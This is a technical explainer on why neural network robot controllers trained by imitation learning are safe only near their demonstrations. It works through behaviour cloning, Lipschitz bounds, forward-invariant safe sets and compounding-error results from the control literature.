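# Why a neural network controller trained only on demonstrations is safe only near its training data, and what an invariant safe set requires

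## Controllers copied from demonstrations, and the terms needed to judge their safety

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. An expert, either a person at the controls or a slower planning algorithm, performs a task many times while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the expert's commands. Engineers then train a neural network to output the expert's command in each recorded situation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded situations as inputs and the expert's commands as labels.

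Suppose a cart carries boxes to a loading dock and stops just short of the wall. An expert has driven it there several hundred times without a collision. A neural network has copied those runs, and its braking commands differ from the expert's by about 1% on average. Is the cart safe when the network drives it?

The small error does not settle whether the controller is safe. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained networks to race a simulated car round an L-shaped track. Their expert, a planning algorithm, broke the limits of the track in 31 of 120 test episodes. It broke them in none when they added a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with a nearby one it can certify as safe. The networks learned from the filtered expert's actions but drove without the filter, and they broke the limits in 24 of 360 episodes,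 about 7%. This happened even though their training data covered more than plain behaviour cloning provides. The network did part of the driving during data collection while the expert supplied the correct actions, so the data included states that the network's own mistakes had produced.

A very large set of demonstrations does not remove the problem by itself. In *MoMa-NMP*, Kan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate about 6.7 million trajectories generated by a planner for a wheeled robot with an arm. Under the network's control, the robot collided with something in 34.1% of held-out simulated problems. The robot had only a partial view of each room, so hidden obstacles explain some of the collisions, but they cannot explain all of them, because further training on states that the network itself had reached cut the rate to 12.3% with the same sensors.

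Cloned controllers can also do well. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on 3.3 hours of driving by a simulator's autopilot. Kieto saw it drive for hours without a collision, including on routes outside the training data, but kept no formal count of collisions, and the roads had no other traffic.

### The robot and its controller as one loop

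The state, x, is the list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For the cart two numbers will do: p, the distance to the wall in metres, and v, the rate at which p changes, which is negative while the cart approaches. The action, u, is what the controller can set, here an acceleration between −1 and 1 metres per second squared. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state:

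x_next = f(x, u)

With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the cart's rule is p_next = p + 0.1v + 0.005u and v_next = v + 0.1u. Control engineers call this system the double integrator, and Cao and Borrelli use the same numbers in one of their test problems.

Many results use continuous time instead, where the dynamics give a rate of change:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f is the drift, the state's rate of change when the action is zero, and g describes how the action affects that rate. For the cart, the equations are dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) start from this form in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, their work on a modified F-16 fighter jet.

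A controller, or policy, is a function π that maps the state to an action. Substituting it into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x_next = f(x, π(x)), or dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)π(x) in continuous time. Without outside disturbances, the starting state and the controller determine every later state.

A robot's actions affect the sensor data on which its later decisions rest, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. This feedback loop separates driving from most supervised learning, such as image labelling, where mislabelling one photograph does not change the next. Say the cart is 2 metres from the wall and closing at 1 metre per second. The expert brakes with u = 0.5, and a tenth of a second later the cart is at p = 1.9025 and v = −0.95. A network that outputs 0.4 takes it to p = 1.902 and v = −0.96. The differences are half a millimetre and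 one centimetre per second, but the network's next input is now a state that may appear in no recording. Such errors can build on one another, which is called compounding error.

Real controllers rarely receive the state itself. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) models the sensors as a function c from states to readings, so the controller's action in state x is π(c(x)). Two states with identical readings therefore get identical actions, even if only one of them has a crate behind the pillar. The notation π(x) is shorthand for π(c(x)), treating the sensors as part of the controller.

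### What behaviour cloning minimises

To train the network, engineers pool all the demonstrations into one list of M pairs, each with a recorded state x_j and the expert's action u_j. Behaviour cloning then looks for the network weights θ that make this average as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/M) Σ ℓ(π(x_j; θ), u_j), summed over j = 1, …, M

The loss ℓ measures how far the network's action is from the expert's, usually as a squared distance. *IF-CPS* (2026), which traces the behaviour of cloned controllers back to their training examples, gives the objective in this form. Cosner and colleagues use the same average, but with sensor readings in place of states.

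The sum J does not include the dynamics f. It also does not record which state followed which, so shuffling the list of demonstrations leaves J unchanged. Two carts with different brakes that happened to produce the same list of pairs would get the same network, though one might stop in time and the other might not. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explicitly assumes that the learner has the expert's trajectories but does not know f.

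The formula also doesn't contain the set of harmless states. If the warehouse declares a strip of floor off limits after the recording, no term in the sum changes. *Keypoint-based Diffusion for Robotic Motion Planning on the NICOL Robot* (2025) describes a motion planner whose training loss includes no collision information, yet which reached a 90% success rate on its test set. The planning algorithm that made the examples had checked for collisions, so the network gets information about walls and joint limits indirectly, through the actions in the data, but only at the recorded states.

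An average also weights each kind of state by its share of the samples. In Kieto's data, 89% of the samples were straight driving and fewer than 5% were right turns. The released network's squared error was nearly twice as high on right turns as on straight road, but this barely raised the overall average.

Engineers check for memorisation by computing the same average on demonstrations kept out of training. This held-out error is a better test, but its states still come from the expert's runs. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared it with the results of 930 trials in which a real robot arm had to pick up a ball. The trials covered several types of network, trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations. The type with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest position, a failure absent from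 the held-out demonstrations because the demonstrator always moved.

That ranking is partly an artefact, since Cowling scored some types over longer stretches of future actions than others. Two types were scored over the same length, so their errors can be compared more fairly. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Error on the training demonstrations predicted success even less well. Networks trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly and succeeded least often. Cowling measured success, not safety, and the two can differ, since an arm that never moves avoids collisions but fails its task. These results therefore concern the gap between predicting actions and performing a task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) ties that gap to coverage, meaning whether the demonstrations include the states that the robot meets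 when it runs.

### The Lipschitz constant

A network can be accurate at a recorded state and badly wrong a millimetre away unless something limits how fast its output changes. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit. For every pair of states x and x′ in the region of interest,

‖π(x) − π(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

With L = 2, two states that are 0.05 apart get actions at most 0.1 apart. A smaller L means a smoother controller. The value of L depends on the units, because the distance between two of the cart's states mixes metres with metres per second.

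Cosner and colleagues require a bound of this kind for the sensors and network combined, in a band around the edge of the region they want to protect. Smoothness also makes the robot's future under a given controller well defined. If the dynamics and the controller are locally Lipschitz, meaning that some finite L holds near each state, then exactly one trajectory leaves each starting state. The constant limits how much the actions at two given states can differ, but it can't be used alone to predict which states the robot will reach.

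### Constraint set, safe set and forward invariance

The constraint set S contains every state in which nothing harmful is happening at that moment. If d(x) is a quantity that stays non-negative exactly when all is well, such as the clearance to the nearest obstacle, then

S = {x : d(x) ≥ 0}

For the cart, S is every state with p ≥ 0, at any speed.

The safe set C is a part of S that the designer wants the robot never to leave. A second function, h, marks it out:

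C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, with C ⊆ S

C is usually smaller than S because a state can be harmless now but make a later failure unavoidable. For example, a cart moving toward a wall at 1 metre per second needs half a metre to stop, even at full braking, so it will hit the wall if it is only 10 centimetres away. A natural C for the cart is the set of states that leave it enough room to stop.

A set is forward invariant if the closed loop never leaves it after starting inside:

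if x(0) ∈ C, then x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0

Kim (2026) defines a safe autonomous system this way in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, as do Cosner and colleagues and Singletary and colleagues. (Kim uses S and C as above, while Singletary and colleagues write C for the constraint set and S for the invariant set inside it.) The property depends on both the set and the closed loop, so retraining the network can destroy it even if the robot and the room stay the same. In discrete time, it is equivalent to f(x, π(x)) ∈ C for every x in C, because if no single step leads out of C, no sequence of steps can.

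Some imitation methods instead define safety as a small deviation from the expert's action, and hand control back to the expert when the deviation might grow too large. Cosner and colleagues object that even a small deviation from a safe controller can take the system out of the safe set C. For example, the expert may be braking as hard as the cart allows at the edge of C, and the cart would then leave C if it braked slightly less.

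### An average over samples and a claim about every state

Behaviour cloning delivers one kind of statement, and safety in the sense of forward invariance needs another.

| | Small cloning error | Forward invariance of C |
|---|---|---|
| States concerned | the M states in the recordings | every state in C, recorded or not |
| Time | one action at each state | the whole future |
| Ingredients | network and recordings | network, dynamics and C |
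| One very bad state | almost vanishes in the average | can make the claim false |

Suppose the cart's recordings hold 100,000 states and the network's mean absolute error over them is 0.01. The network could be off by 0.01 at every state, or it could be exact at 99,000 states and off by 1 at the other 1,000. For this cart, an error of 1 is the difference between full braking and coasting. If those 1,000 states lie in the last half metre before the wall, the cart crashes despite the low mean error.

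Running the robot and counting failures gives better evidence of safety than any cloning error, because the test includes the real dynamics. But it still covers only a sample of runs. Kim argues that without a proof of invariance, a system can fail on its next trial even after a million successes, and adds that published demonstrations typically rest on ten to a hundred trials. Trials can still bound the probability of failure. If the starting states are independent random draws, a million runs without failure put that probability below about three in a million, with 95% confidence, and a hundred put it below about 3%. The first bound would be enough for some robots. Both bounds hold only for starts drawn the same way and runs of the same length, whereas forward invariance also covers rare starts and longer runs.

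Cao and Borrelli acknowledge this limit in their own method, which pushes the network's actions towards safe ones during training. Their guarantees concern the training states. They note that lasting safety also requires a suitable starting state, a valid model of the dynamics and a safe action at every state the robot visits. A small error on demonstrations does not establish any of these conditions. What must an engineer know about, or add to, the network, the data, the dynamics or the controller before that small error can support the claim that the robot never leaves C?

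## What accuracy at the demonstrated states implies about the states nearby

Suppose a network reproduces the expert's action at every recorded state with an error of at most e. If the network's and the expert's actions both change smoothly with the state, the network's error must also be small at nearby states.

To make this exact, write π* for the expert's controller, and let r be the distance from a state x to the nearest recorded state x_j. A network is accurate near its training data, with radius R and margin m, if

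‖π(x) − π*(x)‖ ≤ m for every state x with r ≤ R

The margin m is the largest action error the designer will tolerate, perhaps because the expert brakes early and keeps that much braking in reserve. People who call a cloned controller "safe near the training data" usually mean roughly that its action error stays within m there, which doesn't establish where the robot will go.

### A bound that grows with distance

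The route from the network's action at x to the expert's action at x has three legs. Moving from x to x_j changes the network's action by at most L_net r, where L_net is the network's Lipschitz constant. At x_j the network and the expert differ by at most e. Moving back from x_j to x changes the expert's action by at most L_exp r. Adding the legs gives

‖π(x) − π*(x)‖ ≤ e + (L_net + L_exp) r

Setting the right-hand side equal to m and solving for r gives the radius:

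R = (m − e) / (L_net + L_exp)

Suppose the warehouse cart tolerates an acceleration error of m = 0.1, and that e = 0.01, L_net = 3 and L_exp = 2. Then R = 0.09/5 = 0.018. If the cart is moving at a recorded speed, its position can differ from the recorded one by up to 1.8 centimetres. At 1 metre per second the cart travels about 10 centimetres between samples, so the balls around the samples in a single recording do not touch. Filling the gaps would take many overlapping recordings.

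Better training hardly widens the balls. Cutting e to zero raises R from 0.018 to 0.020, while halving the two Lipschitz constants doubles it.

A sharper version uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference π − π*. This constant is never larger than L_net + L_exp, and it is far smaller when the network has copied the expert's slope as well as its actions. But measuring it requires the expert's actions at states away from the recordings, which the designer lacks. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021) assume a bound on this constant directly in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*.

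Cosner and colleagues remove L_exp in another way. They compare the network's action at x with the expert's action at the nearby recorded state, which gives the bound e + L_net r. Since the expert chose that action for a different state, the expert must keep a safety margin that grows with the distance between the two states. The size of the margin depends on how fast the dynamics and the function h change from state to state.

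### Error at every recorded state

The bound depends on the largest error over the data, but the error measured in training is an average. If the root-mean-square error over M samples is s, the largest single error can be as high as s√M. With 100,000 samples and s = 0.01, that is about 3.2, which is more than the cart's whole range of accelerations.

This premise is easy to check, because one pass over the recordings finds the maximum error. The bound also holds for each recorded state separately. If e_j is the error at x_j, the error at x is at most the smallest value of e_j + (L_net + L_exp)‖x − x_j‖ over all j. A recorded state where the error is too large therefore gets no ball, but the balls around the other recorded states don't shrink.

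Human demonstrations are harder to fit because people don't always act the same way in the same state. If a driver brakes at 0.2 on one run and 0.5 on another from the same state, any network that outputs one value per state will be wrong by at least 0.15 on one of them.

### The network's Lipschitz constant

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L_net exactly from the trained weights is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. For three layers, approximating L_net within any constant factor is also NP-hard, and Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural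 Network Verification*, showed that the problem remains hard even when the network has few inputs.

A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, and the obvious exact method visits every piece. With n units in each hidden layer, ℓ layers including the output layer, and d inputs, the number of pieces can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). For two hidden layers of 64 units, that is about 17 million with two inputs and about 10^50 with fourteen. Froese and colleagues found that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better than this enumeration in the worst case. Exact answers are still possible for small controllers, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a method based on mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

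There is an easy upper bound. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix M_k, which stretches distances by at most its norm ‖M_k‖, and a ReLU never stretches them. Hence

L_net ≤ ‖M_1‖ × ‖M_2‖ × … × ‖M_K‖

Equality would require the direction that each layer stretches most to line up, after passing through that layer, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions rarely line up, and the slack multiplies with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on a function of two variables, where a fine grid search gives a good estimate of the true constant. The last two columns of this table show the results of the formula for R with their figures, using e = 0.01, m = 0.1 and L_exp = 2 as before.

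| Layers | Product of norms | Grid search | R from product | R from grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 | 0.0026 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 0.0003 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 0.000005 | 0.0047 |

At ten layers the easy bound shrinks the certified radius about a thousandfold, although the network itself is only moderately steep.

Estimating the network's steepest slope from samples is dangerous because the samples can miss the steepest point, which makes R too large. For the ten-layer network, the steepest slope at the data points was 10.04. Using that figure would give R = 0.0075, about 60% more than the grid search supports. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that, across the field, some fast statistical estimates are often close to the true value without guaranteeing a bound, while methods with strong guarantees need much more computation.

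The formula needs L_net only within a small ball around each recorded state, so newer methods narrow the gap by bounding it there instead of over all inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute certified upper bounds for such a ball, with computation that grows linearly with the number of layers. When the ball is small enough, their bound is close to the network's actual slope at the centre. A designer can pick a trial radius, compute the local constant within it, and keep the smaller of the trial radius and the radius the formula gives. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses scalable bounds of this general kind to analyse networks in closed loop. NP-hardness is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a plain feedforward network that reads the state directly.

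Cameras are harder to handle because the combined constant for sensor and network is large wherever the image changes abruptly, as when a crate comes out from behind a pillar. Cosner and colleagues, whose network had about 3.4 million parameters, acknowledge that exact constants may be impractical. For their simulated car, they chose safety reserves that were probably much smaller than their theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't explain why the car stayed inside the safe set in every three-second test.

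### A smooth expert

The expert's constant L_exp can be infinite because the expert's action can jump between neighbouring states. If the expert lets the cart coast until the last possible moment and then brakes fully, the action jumps from 0 to 1. A driver's steering also jumps if the driver passes a pillar on the left from one position and on the right from a position a millimetre away. The bound gives no information across such a jump.

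A network with a small L_net also cannot match an expert whose action is continuous but steep. If the expert's action rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.05, a network with L_net = 2 can change by only 0.1 over that distance, so it is wrong by at least 0.45 at one end or the other. Forcing L_net down during training therefore raises e wherever the expert's action changes steeply.

A human expert has no weights to analyse. The recordings give only a lower bound on L_exp, the largest ratio of action difference to state difference between any two samples, and this bound can completely miss how sharply the expert's actions change with the state.

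### A direction that no demonstration explores

Consider a system with two state coordinates and the dynamics

x1_next = 0.9 x1

x2_next = 1.2 x2 + u

With u = 0, x1 shrinks by 10% at each step and x2 grows by 20%. We call a state harmless if |x2| ≤ 1. The expert applies u = −0.7 x2, which gives x2_next = 0.5 x2, so any deviation of x2 from zero halves at each step.

Now suppose every demonstration starts at x2 = 0. The expert keeps x2 at 0, so every recorded action is 0. The controller that always outputs u = 0 fits these recordings perfectly. Its error on held-out demonstrations is also 0 if they also start at x2 = 0.

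The bound applies to this controller without any slack in its premises. Here e = 0, L_net = 0 and L_exp = 0.7, so the action error at distance r from the line x2 = 0 is at most 0.7r, and in fact equals it. Inside the band |x2| ≤ 0.1, the error never exceeds 0.07. If recordings cover the relevant stretch of that line, the controller is accurate near its training data with R = 0.1 and m = 0.07. Starting from x2 = 0.01, it produces this run:

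| Step | x2 with u = 0 | Action error | x2 under the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| 12 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.000002 |
| 13 | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.000001 |
| 26 | 1.145 | 0.801 | below 0.000000001 |

The state leaves the band after 13 steps and the harmless region after 26. Even if the state starts exactly on the line, a push of 0.001 at each step takes it out of the band after 17 steps.

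The expert's own controller is stable and also has zero training error. Every controller of the form u = k x2 has zero training error too, because x2 is zero throughout the data. The closed loop is x2_next = (1.2 + k) x2, so x2 converges to zero only if k lies between −2.2 and −0.2. Training does not favour those values, because the derivative of the loss with respect to k is zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves k at its initial value, and adding the common penalty on large weights pulls it towards 0.

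With k = +0.7 the controller is as smooth as the expert but pushes in the wrong direction. Its action error is 1.4r, which equals (L_net + L_exp) r, so no tighter general bound is possible without further information. The recorded actions are also all the same, so an estimate of L_exp from them would be 0 instead of 0.7. For the controller u = 0, the certified radius would then be infinite.

This depends partly on the unnaturally tidy data. One noiseless demonstration from x2 = 0.01 would contain the action −0.007, and among the controllers u = k x2 only k = −0.7 fits it. Recordings have limited precision, though, and if they resolve actions only to 0.01, −0.007 looks the same as zero. *Learning to control from expert demonstrations* (2022) shows more generally that, with n state variables, n + 1 demonstrations can be enough to construct a stabilising controller, provided among other conditions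 that the expert is smooth and stabilising and that the demonstrations are affinely independent. For two variables, affine independence rules out three demonstrations on one line, and the demonstrations here all lie on one line.

Tu and colleagues give a related example in which one direction is rare in the demonstrations instead of absent. Two coordinates double at each step unless the controller acts, and on average only one of the m demonstrations starts along the second. For large m, there is at least an 18% chance that none does. In that case, a controller that ignores the second coordinate has zero training error, but any deviation in that coordinate doubles at every step. In their experiments, where the starting states spread in all directions, the danger was much smaller. On a linear system, an explicit stability requirement made a small difference, and only when data were scarce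 and the expert was nearly unstable.

A designer who knows the dynamics could also reject k = 0 by calculating 1.2 + k. Behaviour cloning doesn't use the dynamics, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that this matters even for systems that settle by themselves when u = 0. They construct two such systems, each with an expert that stabilises its own system but not the other. The demonstrations cannot be used to tell which system produced them, so a smooth imitator that copies the expert well can still destabilise the system it was trained to control.

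### Why balls around safe states need not be invariant

Let B be the union of the balls of radius R around the recorded states. B is forward invariant if the next state, f(x, π(x)), lies in B for every x in B. This can fail even if every state in B is harmless and the network's action π(x) is within m of the expert's throughout B, because the bound limits the action without accounting for how the dynamics f determine the next state.

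In the example, B is the band |x2| ≤ 0.1. With u = 0, any state in B with |x2| above 0.083 leaves B in a single step, whereas the expert keeps every state in B inside it. Both controllers satisfy the bound, with the same set and the same data.

A narrower band does not help. For a band |x2| ≤ w, the expert moves a state from the edge to 0.5w, so the next state stays inside if the action error is at most 0.5w. The controller u = 0 has an error of 0.7w at the edge, which exceeds this limit for every w.

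The bound also cannot certify the good controllers. With e = 0, it proves the band invariant only if L_net + L_exp is at most 0.5, and L_exp alone is 0.7. Even for a perfect copy of the expert, whose true error is zero, the bound on the error is 1.4w. The bound is the same for k = +0.7, which has the same Lipschitz constant and training error as that copy but leaves the band from x2 = 0.01 in four steps.

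Some balls also contain states from which no controller can keep the system safe. For example, if the cart in a recording only just stops in time, the balls around that recording include states slightly too close to the wall to stop. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) criticise an earlier method that learned to separate safe states from unsafe ones, because its training did not ensure that some action could keep the system among the safe ones. Their own method learns a barrier function h inside a union of balls, with an added condition on how h changes as the system moves.

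Similarly, penalising instability at sampled states during training typically gives no guarantee of stability away from those samples, as Davydov (2025) notes in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*.

### What local accuracy is worth over a short run

Local accuracy still delays divergence. In the example, a state that starts at x2 = δ stays in the band as long as δ × 1.2^t ≤ 0.1, which is 12 steps from 0.01 and 25 from 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 12.6 steps, or 1.3 seconds at ten steps a second. Tu and colleagues give a general bound of this type, where the gap between two trajectories grows by at most a constant factor per step. With a factor of 1.2, the gap can grow about 6 times larger over 10 steps and about 83 million times larger over 100.

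A one-second guarantee can be enough for a task that ends within that time, such as the last half metre of docking, if the designer knows the growth factor and can place the robot accurately at the start. It can also be enough if something else regularly resets the error. For example, a second controller that brought x2 back to within 0.01 at least every 12 steps, without letting the state leave the band, would keep the state in the band indefinitely. The long-run guarantee would then depend on the second controller, which would have to work from every state in which it might take over from the network.

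## How small action errors move the robot away from the demonstrations

In the two-coordinate example, the controller fitted its data perfectly, but a single small deviation still grew on its own. A trained network also makes a new error at almost every step. The robot's path then depends on the size of these errors and on whether the closed loop shrinks or amplifies the resulting deviations.

### The error recursion

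Let d be the distance between the robot's state under the network and the state at the same step of a demonstration from the same start. If the expert took over from both states, the distance between them would change by some factor in one step, and λ is the largest such factor. The network's action also differs from the expert's, and this difference moves the next state by at most e. By the triangle inequality,

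d_next ≤ λd + e

Starting from d = 0, the bound after t steps is e(1 + λ + … + λ^(t−1)), which equals e(λ^t − 1)/(λ − 1) unless λ is exactly 1. With e = 0.001 it allows these deviations:

| Steps | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 25 | 0.0093 | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.050 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.100 | 414,000 |

When λ is below 1, the deviation never exceeds e/(1 − λ), which is 0.01 here. When λ is 1.2, the same error per step can produce a deviation of about 0.47 after 25 steps. These are upper limits, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A real robot would also hit something long before its deviation reached the last figure in the table.

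In this derivation, e bounds the error at the states the robot reaches under the network, but training measures the error at the demonstrated states. An engineer can rearrange the derivation so that e bounds the error at the demonstrated states, but then λ has to describe the robot under the network instead of under the expert. The recordings contain no runs of the robot under the network, so they don't provide that λ.

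The Lipschitz bound from the previous section connects the two. If an action error moves the next state by the same amount, the error at distance d is at most e + (L_net + L_exp)d, and the recursion becomes

d_next ≤ (λ + L_net + L_exp)d + e

In the two-coordinate example, this raises the expert's factor of 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, the same growth factor as under the controller that outputs zero.

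A stronger accuracy requirement, which also covers nearby states, keeps the robot close to the demonstration. Suppose λ is below 1 and the network's error moves the next state by at most (1 − λ)R at every state within R of the demonstration. A robot within R is then at most λR + (1 − λ)R = R away one step later, so by induction it stays within R for the whole run. Simchowitz and colleagues rely on a lemma of this kind. With λ = 0.9 and R = 0.01, the error must stay below 0.001 throughout a tube around the demonstration, including at states that no one recorded. If the tube lies inside the safe set C, the robot stays in C during that run. This result covers only one starting state and a run as long as the demonstration, so it does not establish forward invariance.

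### Discrete actions and the square of the run length

The oldest analysis of compounding error applies most naturally to a robot that chooses from a short list of actions, such as brake, coast and accelerate, and it doesn't use distances. Ross and Bagnell gave the argument in 2010, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates it in a general form.

Let ε be the probability that the network's choice differs from the expert's at a state from the expert's runs, and let each step of a bad run cost at most 1. Until its first wrong choice, the robot visits the same states as the expert, so its first wrong choice comes at any given step with probability at most ε. After that the robot may be in a state that no demonstration contains, and the argument assumes the worst for all the remaining steps. In a run of H steps, the expected extra cost is therefore at most

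ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 for a run of 100 steps and about 20 for a run of 200. If ε is only an average over the run and the errors are concentrated in the early steps, the bound doubles to εH². Ross and Bagnell found a three-state system in which the cost does grow this way. In this analysis, the guarantee on ε improves only with the number of demonstrations, not their length, because the steps within one run depend on each other. Keeping the extra cost constant as H grows can therefore take a number of demonstrations proportional to H².

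Assuming that one mistake ruins the rest of the run is often too pessimistic. DAgger asks the expert for the correct action at states the learner has reached. When the expert could recover from any wrong action with little added loss, this reduces the growth in total loss from H² to H.

Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning can also avoid the square without further contact with the expert if it switches to log-loss. The network outputs a probability for each action, and its loss at each step is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Logarithms add, so the total loss over a run is −log of the probability that the network reproduces the entire run. A network that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.999 at each step reproduces a 100-step run with probability 0.90, but it reproduces all of 1,000 recorded runs of that length with a probability below 10^−43.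 A network that always matches the expert reproduces them all with probability 1, so the data easily separate the two.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the chance that the controller departs from the expert's actions anywhere in a run then falls as log|Π|/n, up to a constant, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate controllers. This rate doesn't depend on the run's length, H. So if a collision adds 1 to the loss and ends the run, the bound on the extra collision risk doesn't grow with H. If every step can add 1 to the loss, the bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

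The result holds only if the candidate controllers include the expert's own and the network uses the same parameters at every step. With a separate controller for each step, the total error again grows with the square of the number of steps. This can also happen when the expert's actions are random.

### Why these bounds fail for continuous actions

Both analyses count a step as correct only if the network picks exactly the expert's action. If the expert brakes the cart at 0.5 and the network brakes at 0.499, the step counts as wrong. A network that is always off by 0.001 therefore has ε = 1, and the bound εH² exceeds H, the maximum total cost of a run.

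More data doesn't fix this. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that estimates a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope at most 1, from its exact values at n random points. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n. But between two sampled points the function can take a continuum of values, and in the worst case the learner has no chance of predicting the right one exactly. Log-loss has the same problem, because a continuous probability distribution gives zero probability to any single number.

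We have to measure distances instead of checking for exact matches, which brings back λ. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the robot is stable under the network, the extra cost is at most a constant times the sum of the action errors at the expert's states. This bound is the rearranged recursion with λ below 1. Can a learner that has only the demonstrations ensure this stability?

### Two stable systems with identical demonstrations

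Simchowitz and colleagues answer no, even for robots that are about as forgiving as possible. Their stability assumption compares two runs with different starting states and different actions. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

‖x_(t+1) − x′_(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖, summed over k = 1, …, t

With C = 1, this is the error recursion written out over t steps, with ρ in place of λ. A larger C allows a deviation to grow at first before it fades. The condition must hold both when the robot follows a list of commands and when the expert drives it with perturbed actions. The effect of a push on such a robot fades whether or not anyone corrects it.

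The core of their proof is the pair of systems mentioned in the previous section, which have two coordinates each. For one value of a free parameter, they are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| x1_next | 1.25 x1 + 0.375 x2 + u1 | −0.9375 x1 + 0.375 x2 + u1 |
| x2_next | −0.375 x1 + 0.5 x2 + u2 | 0.5 x2 + u2 |
| Expert's u1 | −1.25 x1 − 0.375 x2 | 0.9375 x1 − 0.375 x2 |
| Expert's u2 | 0.375 x1 | 0 |

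Each system settles to zero when both actions are zero. Each expert sets x1 to zero in one step and halves x2 at each step. If the demonstrations start with x1 = 0, they are identical in the two systems, and the expert's only nonzero action is u1 = −0.375 x2.

If the experts swap systems, x1 grows by a factor of about 2.19 per step in both. Near zero, a smooth controller that matches the recordings has the form u1 = a x1 − 0.375 x2, and the data do not determine a. In system A, x1 is multiplied by 1.25 + a at each step, so it shrinks only if a lies between −2.25 and −0.25. In system B, the factor is a − 0.9375, so a must lie between −0.0625 and 1.9375. No value of a satisfies both conditions. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.156, still lets x1 grow by 9% per step in both systems.

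Copying an expert can destabilise a system that is stable without control. When system A runs alone, a rise in x1 pushes x2 down, and the term 0.375 x2 then pulls x1 back. The demonstrated action cancels exactly that term, so a learner that copies it removes the system's own correction without learning what the expert put in its place.

If a network started at x1 = 0 and acted perfectly there, the problem would never arise. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of starting states, where the expert's action is a curved function that the network can only estimate. The expert reaches zero from that region in one step, but the network lands slightly off along x1, and this displacement then grows.

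### Exponential growth with the length of the run

Theorem 1 turns this into a statement about every learning algorithm. Let ε_n = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of inputs to the unknown curved function and s measures how smooth it is. With n demonstrations, a good algorithm can reduce the error at the expert's states to about ε_n. But for any algorithm that returns a simple controller, at least one system in the family makes the expected extra cost at least

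C_2 × min{1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

A simple controller here is a smooth function of the state, possibly plus noise with the same distribution in every state. L is its Lipschitz constant, M bounds its curvature, and C_2 doesn't depend on H or n. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps, 131 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. With k = 4 and s = 2, ε_n is 1/√n, so offsetting the factor of 131 at 100 steps takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

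The second term caps the growth. A learner can avoid the instability by departing from the expert's actions near zero, as the zero controller does, and the cap reflects the penalty for this departure. The cap falls as L and M rise, roughly because a controller that bends sharply can confine the departure to a smaller region. With L = 2 and M = 5, the cap is C_2/20.

The theorem restricts the controller, but it applies to any training method that never tries anything out on the robot. This includes behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals from the demonstrations, and methods that know the cost function. Theorem 2 shows that the large costs occur with at least some fixed probability, so a few rare runs do not explain the average.

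Some robots don't settle when left alone; a balancing robot, for example, falls over when its motors stop. For systems that only the expert stabilises, Theorem 4 gives a lower bound of C_2 × min{2^H ε_n, 1} that holds for every controller, including those with memory, randomness or abrupt jumps. The factor 2^H passes 1,000 after 10 steps and a million after 20. The proof requires a state with many coordinates, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps, and Simchowitz and colleagues suspect that some such requirement is unavoidable.

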